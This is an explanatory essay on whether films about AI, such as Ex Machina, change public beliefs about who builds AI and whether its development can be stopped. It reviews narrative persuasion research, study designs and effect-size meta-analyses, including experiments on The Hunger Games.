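# How fictional AI stories shape public beliefs about controlling AI development

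## What is being asked, and how a film's effect is measured

Popular films have long featured fictional AI, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the military system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984). Psychologists and communication researchers study whether following stories like these changes people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions, a process they call narrative persuasion. Much of their evidence comes from films on other subjects, especially nuclear war and climate change. The best-known case is *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. Applying those results to AI assumes that stories about AI affect audiences in similar ways, which may not be true.

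One scene in *Ex Machina* (2014), which Alex Garland wrote and directed, bears directly on who controls AI. Nathan, the founder of the world's most popular search engine, has built a conscious robot named Ava in a secluded house. Caleb, a young programmer from the company, has spent most of a week testing her, and asks why Nathan made her. In Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, a transcript of the film, Nathan calls the question odd and says strong AI has been inevitable for decades: "The variable was 'when,' not 'if.'" He describes Ava as less a decision than "an evolution" and says the next model will be the real breakthrough. He adds that AIs will one day look back on humans the way humans look at fossil skeletons. Caleb replies with Robert Oppenheimer's line about becoming Death, the destroyer of worlds.

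A viewer might conclude from this that one brilliant man builds such machines out of sight, and perhaps also that nobody could have prevented it. These ideas are in tension, since if everything depends on one man, he could have declined, but a viewer may not notice. Another viewer might decide that Nathan is a drunk making excuses, and leave the cinema surer than before that people choose to build AI. In an interview, Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, Garland said that "if something can happen it will happen", and that caution or even alarm may be right, "but not to the point where you stop doing it". Garland's own view is poor evidence of what audiences concluded.

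### Three beliefs about control

The term *control beliefs* covers three beliefs about how AI development works. The first is about who builds advanced AI, such as a lone inventor, a handful of companies, a government laboratory, or thousands of engineers in many countries. The second is about whether anyone can stop its development. This belief can have more than one part, because a person may think that a company could halt its own project but that no government could halt every project. The third is about whether companies or countries must race because each expects the others to go ahead regardless.

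These are all beliefs about the current situation and what is possible, not about whether AI is dangerous or what anyone should do. A researcher can turn each into a statement ("No government could stop companies from developing more powerful AI") and ask people how much they agree, for example on a scale from 1 to 7.

These beliefs are only loosely connected. Someone who thinks a race is unavoidable will probably think that stopping is hard, but could also believe that a treaty would end the race. Nathan thinks AI was inevitable even though he sees no rival close behind. Earlier in the film he dismisses his competitors as fixated on making money from shopping and social media. A single score for "fatalism about AI" would combine these beliefs, so a study that used one could not show which of them *Ex Machina* had changed in its audience.

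In late 2026, AI is widely used in everyday life and politicians argue openly about who controls it. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), rests on the control belief that governments acting together can set limits. The subject is also prominent in cinemas. In *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, Pandey (2026) counted four films about technology leaders in a single autumn. One of them, *Artificial*, opens on Christmas Day with Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its studio is selling it as the story of an "artificial intelligence arms race" and a battle over who should control the technology. People who read the advertisement therefore encounter a famous AI developer and the idea of a race before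 they see the film.

### What else a film might change

A film could change a viewer's other attitudes and beliefs without changing their control beliefs. A *risk belief* is a judgement of how likely or how bad a danger is. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much a person thinks about it. *Efficacy* is the belief that one's own or collective action can reduce the danger. A *policy preference* is what a person wants government or companies to do, such as regulate AI development, pause it or speed it up.

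Efficacy is easy to confuse with the belief that AI development can be stopped. A person may be sure that the world's governments could halt AI development if they chose, but also sure that writing to her member of parliament would achieve nothing. Control beliefs also do not fully determine policy preferences. If a film persuades two people that rival countries are bound to race, one may want her government to go faster and the other may want it to negotiate.

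Studies of earlier films, none about AI, often measured these outcomes separately. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked about the salience of nuclear war and about people's belief in the efficacy of their own political actions. *Moving Pictures?*, a paper on films and political attitudes, describes a study of *Malcolm X* (1992) in which Davis and Davenport separately measured racial consciousness, the importance people gave to race relations, and knowledge of Malcolm X. It also describes an experiment on *JFK* (1991) in which viewers had weaker intentions to vote or give money to a political campaign after seeing the film.

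The *JFK* result shows that a disturbing film does not always stir people to act. Steyaert (1985) predicted that *The Day After* would also weaken viewers' intention to act, because it would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. A film about AI could plausibly do the same by making disaster seem more likely and a remedy more remote. A researcher who asked only about fear would get a result that campaigners would find encouraging, but would miss any drop in viewers' intention to act.

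### Kinds of study

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to get the story and others to get something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in their politics, their taste for science fiction and even traits that nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance comes from what the researchers gave them. Such experiments provide the best evidence that a story *caused* a change.

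The measured effect depends heavily on what the comparison group watches, reads or does. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is an experiment on American science funding, not AI policy or AI fiction, but its design is instructive. It tested a tool with which people and an AI system write a story together, here about a medical appointment 14 months away because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by an immunotherapy. A third used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Because the ready-made story also favours science, it helps to rule out the possibility that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The celebrity task rules out the pleasure of writing with a machine as the explanation. The researchers scored how close the issue felt separately from what people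 thought about funding. An equally careful experiment on *Ex Machina* would need at least one other gripping film for comparison, since a group that watched nothing would not show whether the AI plot mattered or whether any tense film would have the same effect.

Experiments achieve this clarity under somewhat artificial conditions. Participants watch because researchers ask them to. They often watch alone, often see only a clip, and usually answer questions straight afterwards. Some would never have chosen the film, and they may respond more or less strongly than the people who do choose it. A study of one film also doesn't show how other films affect their viewers.

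Some experimenters question people twice. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of nonfiction, such as news features and white papers. Asking twice lets researchers subtract each person's starting point, which makes small changes easier to detect. But people remember their first answers and may stick to them, or may guess what the study is about.

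When a film reaches millions of people in one night, researchers cannot randomly assign who watches it, so they survey people before and after the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* and again afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening itself, before and after the programme. When the surveys are weeks apart, other news can change people's minds in between. Surveying people hours apart leaves little time for that, but it measures only immediate reactions, and the advance publicity may already have influenced the "before" answers. Both methods measure all the change between two dates, and the film is only one of its possible causes.

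Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations by comparing viewers with non-viewers, as Steyaert did with 63 undergraduates who answered questionnaires before and after the broadcast. This comparison can be misleading, for reasons explained below.

A correlational survey is cheaper. Researchers ask people once how many AI films they watch and what they believe about AI, then check whether the answers are correlated. If heavy viewers are more likely to think AI is unstoppable, the films may have caused that belief. But people who already believe it may enjoy such films more, or being young and interested in technology may lead people both to watch the films and to hold the belief. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right. Ordinary opinion polls on AI show even less about the effect of films, because they measure how common a belief is but usually not where people got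 it.

Content analysis is the systematic coding of what films show. Researchers take a defined set, such as every AI film above some box-office figure in a given period, and two or more coders record for each film whether a lone inventor builds the machine, whether anyone tries to stop it and whether a rival appears. A critics' selection such as ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), which runs from HAL to the family comedy *WALL-E*, is a good guide to famous films but cannot show how often any plot occurs. Even a perfect count would not measure how films affect audiences. It therefore could not test the forecast in Chow's *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (2026), which suggests that a slew of films about tech villains could harm the industry's AI ambitions, or else backfire on Hollywood.

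Case reports describe how a film affected a particular person. According to ABC News, President Reagan watched the hacking thriller *WarGames* the week it was released in 1983, then questioned military leaders about how realistic it was. A report like this can show that a film reached someone with power and what that person did next, but not what would have happened without the film. Case reports also don't show how often films have such effects, because people retell these stories for being striking.

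### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into an effect size, written *d*:

d = (average of the story group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. In an invented example, people rate the statement "Nobody can stop the development of advanced AI" from 1 to 7. Those who saw the film average 4.6, those who saw another film average 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6, so d = (4.6 − 4.2) ÷ 1.6 = 0.25.

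By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the film group agrees more strongly than about 60 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The two groups' answers overlap almost entirely, though the difference may still be a lot for one film.

If people's answers had varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same 0.4-point gap would have given *d* = 0.5. On its own, *d* also does not show how far to trust the result. With 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.25 runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.64, which includes no effect. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.34.

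### Viewers minus non-viewers

For a film that people chose to watch, the usual calculation is the change among viewers minus the change among non-viewers. Economists call it difference-in-differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these shares of people agree that nobody can stop AI development:

| | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 50% | 58% | +8 |
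| Non-viewers | 40% | 43% | +3 |

Estimated effect = (58 − 50) − (43 − 40) = 5 percentage points

Cruder comparisons give larger answers. A survey taken only after the film would show a 15-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, but 10 of those points were there beforehand because of self-selection, meaning that people who choose to watch a film already differ from those who do not. A survey that followed only viewers would show an 8-point change, which would include the effect of anything else that moved opinion that month. *ECON 730*, a university course on causal inference, warns that both kinds of comparison mislead when people select themselves into a treatment. *Difference-in-Differences in Python*, a tutorial, explains how the double subtraction helps. Subtracting each group's "before" from its "after" removes fixed differences between the groups, and subtracting the non-viewers'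 change from the viewers' change removes any trend that both groups share.

The formula does not remove a trend that affects only one group. Suppose the people who chose the film were also reading more about AI that month, and would have moved by 6 points without seeing it. The film then accounts for 2 points, but the formula still gives 5. Self-selection still biases the estimate, because the two groups' views would have changed by different amounts even without the film.

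Publicity biases the estimate the other way, making the film's effect look too small. Suppose that nothing else happened that month, and that non-viewers moved by 3 points because they saw the trailers, read the arguments in the press and listened to friends who had watched. The film and the publicity and discussion around it then moved viewers by the full 8 points, but the formula subtracts 3 of those as background change. If trailers had already raised future viewers from 46 to 50 per cent before the first interview, the estimate misses another 4 points. There is some evidence for early effects of this kind. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studied audiences for the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), reports in The State of SIE, a publication on entertainment with social aims, that an event with a fixed release date makes people seek out more information before it arrives.

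So the same 5 points could be too high or too low, and the four percentages in the table don't show which. Researchers can partly address this by asking people beforehand whether they plan to watch, then comparing those who did with those who missed the film because of a late shift or a sick child. They can also interview the same people several times over the preceding months to see whether the opinions of future viewers and non-viewers were already diverging. Schofield and Pavelchak's survey can't show this because it had only one interview before the broadcast, two weeks ahead.

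## How a story can change what people believe

Surveys before and after a film can show that viewers' opinions changed, but not how. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Some imply that a single gripping film about AI could change a belief, while another implies that only years of similar films would. Nearly all the tests of these mechanisms used stories about other subjects, such as murder, pregnancy and euthanasia, so the predictions about AI films are largely untested.

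### Absorption in the story

The best-known mechanism is *transportation*, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which attention, feeling and mental imagery all focus on the story's events. An absorbed reader temporarily loses track of facts that contradict the story, experiences its events almost firsthand and grows attached to its characters. Any of these effects could leave her with beliefs that the story implies but never states.

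Their main test used a nine-page story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students rated statements about related issues, such as whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and answered 15 questions about how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed students tended to give answers more in line with the story. Whether they had read it as a newspaper report or as a short story from a fiction magazine made almost no difference to their absorption or beliefs. If the same holds for films, knowing that Ava is invented may do little to stop *Ex Machina* from influencing a viewer's beliefs.

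Green and Brock tested whether people who already feared psychiatric patients found the murder story more absorbing. Among 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, those beliefs did not predict absorption. The researchers then deliberately reduced absorption in a story about a boy and his dog, stranded and starving on the ice, who will not kill each other for food. Some students read normally, while others looked for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. Those who looked for difficult words were less absorbed and agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86 for normal readers. People who had read no story, or an unrelated one, averaged 4.50.

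This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption causes belief change, but it is not decisive, because hunting for words may also have made the story harder to follow. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a true-or-false test of the plot, but it remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of comprehension.

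A viewer absorbed in *Ex Machina* should therefore come away more willing to believe that one man could build such a machine. This effect depends on the film absorbing her. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), a study of 152 students, found that those who were more absorbed in a story tended to judge it more realistic. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the research, adds that personal experience can deepen absorption when it fits the story but probably disrupts it when it doesn't. A programmer who knows how many people work on a large AI model may be less absorbed because she finds it implausible that Nathan, the film's inventor, works alone.

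A story may also fail to change a belief that is too far from its plot. In the first two murder experiments, absorption was not reliably related to a general belief that the world is unjust, but a clear difference appeared in the third, which had far more participants. Nathan's solitary work is on screen for much of *Ex Machina*, while his competitors are mentioned only in a passing insult, so the film is unlikely to change beliefs about rivalry much.

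### Objections that viewers don't make

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, proposed that absorption makes a story more persuasive because absorbed viewers have little wish to interrupt it, so they do less *counterarguing*, or silent objecting. In 2008 Emily Moyer-Gusé, a communication researcher, extended the idea to other kinds of resistance, including reactance, the urge to push back when somebody seems to be telling you what to do.

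On this account, Nathan's remark that strong AI was always a matter of "when" should meet fewer objections in the film than it would in a newspaper column. A viewer who is wondering what Nathan has planned for Caleb may not stop to ask how he knows, as a reader of the column might.

The evidence that absorption persuades people by reducing counterarguing is mixed. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers marked fewer "false notes" in the murder story. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, showed 367 undergraduates either a teen drama or a nonfiction programme about unplanned pregnancy. Among the drama's viewers, those who were more absorbed counterargued more. Counterarguing also had no clear relation to viewers' intentions to practise safe sex, which it was supposed to help explain.

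The questionnaire may partly explain this result, since it did not separate objections to the message from objections to what the characters did. A viewer who silently begs Caleb not to trust Ava is objecting to a character's choice while thoroughly absorbed in the film.

The results for reactance fitted the theory better. Viewers who thought the drama was trying to persuade them reported more reactance, and those who reported more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safe sex. Among viewers of the openly educational programme, noticing the persuasion did not go with more reactance. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that people may resent a lesson disguised as entertainment more than an open one. An AI film might then lose some of its influence if viewers saw it as part of a campaign for regulation or as an advertisement for the industry.

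### Taking a character's side

Identification means seeing events through a character's eyes and sharing that character's feelings and goals. It differs from absorption, because a viewer can be absorbed in a story while watching as an outsider. In the pregnancy study, viewers who identified with the drama's characters counterargued less.

*Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (De Graaf, Hoeken, Sanders and colleagues, 2012) tested whether identifying with a character changes readers' attitudes. In two experiments, with 120 and 200 participants, people read a story told from the point of view of one of two opposed characters. Polletta and Redman (2020), in *When do stories change our minds?*, describe one of the stories, in which two sisters disagree about how to care for their terminally ill mother. Readers who followed the sister in favour of euthanasia were more likely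 to endorse it as a policy than those who followed the sister in favour of long-term care. In both experiments, identification helped to explain the effect of viewpoint on attitudes.

The same AI plot could therefore teach different lessons. A viewer who identifies with the inventor shares his ambition, sees interference as an obstacle and has a motive to accept his excuse that someone would have built the machine anyway. A viewer who identifies with a victim sees a reckless choice that somebody could have prevented. In *Ex Machina*, a viewer who sides with Ava may blame her inventor for locking her up rather than for building her. But all these viewers watched one man build her, so identification gives no reason to expect them to differ about who builds advanced AI. De Graaf and colleagues measured attitudes, so extending their result to beliefs about whether anyone can stop AI development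 requires a further assumption.

A director has only partial control over whom viewers side with. In *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016) gave law students and others a story about a lawyer in conflict with another character, then repeated the study with medical students and others, using a story about a doctor. Both the story's viewpoint and the reader's field of study affected how readers identified with the characters. Software engineers watching *Ex Machina* may feel closer to Caleb or Nathan than the rest of the audience does, whichever character's viewpoint the film takes.

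Sympathy for a character may also have no political effect, or one that campaigners don't want. Polletta and Redman review an experiment with a story about a 15-year-old boy who struggles with obesity in a neighbourhood without nutritious food. Readers who learned more about his thoughts and feelings were less likely to empathize with him or to support a public remedy. The review also covers research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that television news reports centred on one person led viewers to blame individuals and to prefer changes in individual behaviour to government action.

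Later studies of news stories about indebted farmers and gay rights found that personal stories could convey the responsibility of governments and other powerful bodies. Iyengar's findings may have differed because the kind of report he studied often featured criminals or mothers on welfare, whom audiences were readier to blame. A film about a single arrogant founder also gives audiences someone easy to blame, so they may conclude that the industry needs better people and not think about rules.

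### Scenes that come easily to mind

A vivid scene might change a belief without absorption or sympathy. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can bring an example to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did.

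AI films make it easy to picture machines that kill or escape, so this mechanism most directly predicts that viewers will see AI as riskier. Its effect on beliefs about stopping AI depends on what the film shows. In *2001*, the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL's memory by hand, which makes it easy to picture switching a machine off, while *Ex Machina* ends with Ava walking free. Both scenes concern one machine. Halting development across an industry would probably involve inspectors, permits and meetings, which films rarely show, so viewers may find it hard to imagine and therefore judge it unlikely.

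The mechanism can fail when people recognize where the picture came from. Carroll's students imagined an upcoming election between two real candidates, but a person asked about AI policy may think of Skynet, remember that it comes from an action film and disregard it. A new film may also add little for someone who has had the same picture in mind since childhood. An experiment could then find no effect even though such films had shaped the viewer's beliefs years earlier.

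### The same pattern in many films

*Cultivation* theory deals with the effects of years of viewing. The American communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues, who developed it from the late 1960s, proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as resembling the world on the screen. Their best-known example was crime. Television showed far more violence than most viewers would ever encounter, and heavy viewers estimated real danger to be higher than light viewers did.

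Cultivation theory predicts that people who watch many AI films will come to believe whatever those films have in common, even if no single film has a measurable effect. The theory fails if the films have little in common on the point in question. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, roughly distinguishes two storylines in films, one about a machine with a body that tries to be more human and the other about a computer system that wants to rule over people. Neither is about a contest between companies or countries. If the distinction is right, long exposure should do more to make people think AI has a will of its own than to persuade them that rivals must race. However, the paper is not a content analysis and does not count how often a lone inventor or a rival appears.

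Gerbner also wrote about a time when a few networks showed much the same things to everyone. Today's viewers choose from thousands of titles, so self-selection is a larger problem. Even in the older surveys, critics found that the link between viewing and fear shrank or vanished when they adjusted for several differences between heavy and light viewers at once. Surveys of science fiction fans about AI have the same problem.

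### Whether fiction should count as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a 2007 essay that people should not learn about AI from films. He said that people who answer a question about real AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* are generalizing from fictional evidence. Storytellers choose events for drama and must settle on one course of events, whereas a careful forecaster would assign probabilities to many. Yudkowsky thought films mislead even viewers who know the story is untrue, because these viewers start from the film's scenario, adjust it too little and neglect possibilities that no film has shown them.

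This is hard to fault as a point about evidence. An observation supports one belief over another only if it is more likely when the first belief is true than when the second is. Even if advanced AI comes from thousands of engineers in many countries, Alex Garland had good reason to put one founder in a secluded house in *Ex Machina*, since a thriller can't follow thousands of people. The film would look much the same whoever builds AI, so it gives viewers almost no evidence about who does.

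Films can still help people think, despite this argument. A character could explain why two companies that distrust each other might both continue a project that neither wants. A viewer can judge that reasoning as she would judge a philosopher's thought experiment, then find out whether real companies are in that position. Her evidence comes from that research, and the film only suggests what to research. Yudkowsky would answer that the film also makes her less likely to consider other possibilities, which is a fair warning for viewers who investigate only the scenario they saw.

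Hermann offers a different defence, arguing that fictional AI is a dramatic device and a metaphor. Ava looks human because the plot requires Caleb, and the audience, to forget that she is a machine. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, stands for the wish to be accepted as an equal. HAL can represent organizations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws, and Skynet can represent a person's helplessness against a system that nobody can challenge.

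This supports Yudkowsky more than it opposes him, because Hermann also thinks that literal readings mislead people about real AI. It also gives a reason to value the films anyway, since a story about HAL may help someone think about how large organizations hide mistakes. But Hermann is interpreting films, not reporting how audiences respond to them. Readers of the murder story took it literally enough that it could affect their views about psychiatric patients, and a viewer of *The Terminator* may do the same with military computers. Hermann's contrast with real technology is also dated. The real examples in 2021 were the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Sophia, a robot whose actions people had scripted. AI systems can now carry out long tasks by themselves, so stories about machines that act without step-by-step instructions are closer to reality than they were.

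The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that popular fiction gives its audience "synthetic experiences" that train them to think in slightly different ways, according to Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young's summary for Good Authority, a political science site. For example, someone who has never seen a real weapons laboratory may have encountered several in fiction.

If they are right, this helps explain why the habit Yudkowsky criticizes is so common, but it does not show that the habit is sound. Pilots can learn from flight simulators because engineers have checked the simulators against real aircraft, but nobody checks whether a film like *Ex Machina* matches a real laboratory. It is also uncertain whether synthetic experience changes views of AI. Carpenter and Young surveyed attitudes to autonomous weapons and found a link with science fiction viewing only among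 the most devoted fans.

Telling viewers that a film is only fiction may not help much either. The fiction label had little effect on Green and Brock's readers, and any scepticism it prompts may fade. In the pregnancy study, viewers who had identified with the drama's characters felt more vulnerable to an unplanned pregnancy, and this link was stronger two weeks later than straight after the programme. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suspect that viewers at first discounted the drama as fiction but later stopped, though they did not test this explanation.

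### Agreeing on the message, disagreeing about what follows

Most of these mechanisms are based on the assumption that a film has a message that viewers either absorb or don't. Scholars of media audiences have long doubted this. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the reception of *The Day After*, summarizes their work. From the late 1970s, the British scholars Stuart Hall and David Morley, among others, argued that a programme can be interpreted in many ways. Celeste Condit, an American scholar of rhetoric, added that viewers may agree on what a programme means and still judge it differently, depending on their existing values.

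Both sides of the debate over *The Day After* thought it supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, although its makers called it apolitical. Campaigners for a freeze organized viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence warned that the film would overwhelm the public and lead people to favour policies that harmed the United States.

Viewers can draw different policy conclusions from the same film because its message is at most one premise in their reasoning, and they supply the others. Two people may agree that *Ex Machina* is about a company building something dangerous in secret. The one who trusts the state may want government inspectors in every laboratory. The other may think governments are worse than companies at keeping dangerous things safe, and so want many companies to publish their work so that nobody has a monopoly.

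Strong feelings do not necessarily bring people with opposing views together. Polletta and Redman describe a study in which participants read about a person in economic need. Those with strongly individualistic beliefs tended to blame the person and oppose government help, and the naturally most empathetic individualists were even less likely to support it. The researchers suspected that these people suppressed sympathy that conflicted with their politics. A frightening AI film could likewise make a committed opponent of AI regulation oppose it more strongly.

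Viewers can also interpret only the films that someone paid to make. Overpeck cites scholars who argue that commercial ownership and the need for advertisers narrow what mainstream media present, and reports that a reference to the deployment of American Pershing missiles in Western Europe was cut from *The Day After*. If studios repeatedly avoid the same subjects, they could produce the kind of recurring pattern that cultivation requires.

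Differences in judgement can also hide an effect from researchers. If a film raises support for regulation in half its audience and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, average support will not change. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask viewers what message they took from the film, whether they believed it and what they wanted done, then compare people who held different values before watching.

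## Experiments that give people stories and measure the change

Many researchers have randomly assigned some people to read, hear or watch a story, then compared their answers with those of people who did not. Most of the stories were about health, prejudice or politics. Of the experiments described at length below, one used stories about rebellion, one used stories about climate change, and one asked people to write about cuts to science funding or attacks on satellites. These experiments give an idea of how much a film about AI might change opinion and for how long, but none of them tested such a film.

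### The average effect

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. The correlation between receiving a story and giving answers in line with it was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people), 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies, 7,132 people), 0.17 for intentions (28 studies, 5,211 people) and 0.23 for behaviour (5 studies, 978 people). If the groups are of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to an effect size *d* by the formula d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), so 0.17 becomes about 0.35.

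*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 77 experiments, with 24,380 people in 12 countries. The experiments used films, television, radio and podcasts, but no printed stories. In 63 of them, the comparison group received either no message or an unrelated one. The average effect size across all kinds of outcome was 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33).

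A third meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), covered 14 studies that compared the persuasive effects of a story with those of a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, both immediately afterwards and later. The table gives the effect sizes from all three meta-analyses.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: story against no story | Rahmani and colleagues: story against nothing or an unrelated message | Oschatz and Marker: story against plain message, straight afterwards | The same comparison, later |
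|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 | not measured | 0.15 |

Compared with no story, a story usually has a small to medium effect. Rahmani and colleagues found almost the same average effect for dramas commissioned to teach a lesson (0.23) as for ordinary entertainment (0.24), which includes most AI films. They also noted that attitudes tended to change on the specific issues in the story, and that few experiments had changed people's broader values.

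The meta-analysis found much less evidence about two other outcomes. Only four studies measured how important people thought an issue was, which is close to salience, and the average effect of 0.16 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average effect on people's perceptions of what others tend to do was 0.02. This is the closest outcome to a belief about whether rivals will race, although neighbours' habits differ greatly from the strategy of a company or a government.

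The setting also seems to matter. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.28 online, but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the confidence interval included zero. Field experiments more often used purpose-made educational dramas, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same story had a stronger effect in a laboratory-like setting than in the field. People who watch an AI film at home while looking at their phones are probably more like participants in field experiments than those in laboratory ones.

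Meta-analyses can also overestimate an effect if researchers publish only their successes. Rahmani and colleagues checked whether small studies reported larger effects, a common sign of this problem, and found no such pattern. However, they may have inflated the average slightly by counting a change in either direction as persuasion when a study had no clear prediction about the direction.

### Stories against plain messages

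A film may change people's minds without changing them more than an article that makes the same claims. The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that stories have a small advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 14 experiments and found an average advantage of 0.23 across all outcomes (interval −0.13 to 0.60) and 0.01 for beliefs alone.

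*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015), a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 people, found a correlation of 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, or an effect size of about 0.13. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics were more closely linked to beliefs and attitudes, and stories to intentions. It suggests this is because beliefs depend mainly on thinking and intentions more on feeling.

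On this evidence, an essay arguing that no government can stop AI might persuade someone just as well as a film with the same message, if she read it. The film's advantage may be that she would choose to watch it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories could be attracting large and varied audiences. None of the experiments they reviewed tested this by comparing stories with plain messages while letting people skip both.

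It is less clear whether films persuade better than printed stories. Shen, Sheer and Li found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. In Oschatz and Marker's smaller set of studies, stories' advantage over plain messages was slightly larger in print, but the difference was not reliable. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, an experiment with 1,085 British adults, tested this more directly by presenting one climate story as text, audio or animation. The researchers found that the video could increase donations.

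### Rebellion and *The Hunger Games*

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on whether dystopian fiction changes people's views about political action. The experiments mainly used *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenager becomes the symbol of a revolt against a government that forces children to fight to the death. Participants read a passage from the series and watched about 18 minutes of clips. They then rated how justified they found various actions against a government seen as unjust, on a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). A control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything.

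The first experiment, in April 2015, used 272 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group saw *The Hunger Games* and another saw *Divergent*, a similar series about a young rebel. The second used 408 students from 28 American colleges, some of whom watched fights and car crashes from the *Fast and Furious* films. The third used 293 students at one university, some of whom read and watched news about the violent protests against Thailand's government in 2013 and 2014.

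Across all three experiments, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* gave armed rebellion an average rating of 27, compared with 20 in the control groups. The averages were 27 and 21 for violent protest, 34 and 28 for damaging property, and 34 and 30 for cyber-attacks. Civil disobedience, which most people already accepted, averaged 73 and 74. The story made people somewhat more tolerant of violence, though the average viewer still leaned against it.

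The *Fast and Furious* group helps show whether any violent film would have had the same effect. Writing for Good Authority, Jones and Paris reported that these students were not significantly more accepting of political violence than the control group. The two sets of clips contained similar amounts of violence, but the comparison is imperfect because the *Fast and Furious* clips lasted less than six minutes in total, much shorter than the other set.

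The third experiment gave weaker results than the first two. The average rating for violent protest was 30 after *The Hunger Games*, 25 in the control group and 23 after the Thai news. Only the difference between *The Hunger Games* and the news was statistically significant. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which test for a change only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. The pooled results for violent protest and armed rebellion would still be significant with two-tailed tests, but the third experiment alone does not show that the story made students more accepting of violence than they would have been without it.

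In the same experiment, students also rated how *effective* different actions were against injustice. These ratings resemble control beliefs more than moral judgements do. Violent action scored 41 after *The Hunger Games*, 38 in the control group and 33 after the news. Again, only the difference between the story and the news was significant, so this is weak evidence that the story changed students' beliefs about which actions work.

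Jones and Paris found no sign that dark fiction makes audiences distrustful or apathetic, as many people worry it does. Trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and intention to take part in politics averaged 63 and 60. Support for open political debate rose by about 3 points. They measured political efficacy only in the third experiment. There, people's confidence in their own political ability averaged 69 after the story and 68 in the control group, and their belief that the political system responds to people like them averaged 57 and 53.

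With fewer than 200 people in that comparison, the confidence interval for the last difference runs from about −4 to 12 points, so a large drop in efficacy is unlikely but a small one is possible. The result also comes from stories in which ordinary people fight back, sometimes successfully. An AI film in which every attempt to stop the machine fails might have a different effect.

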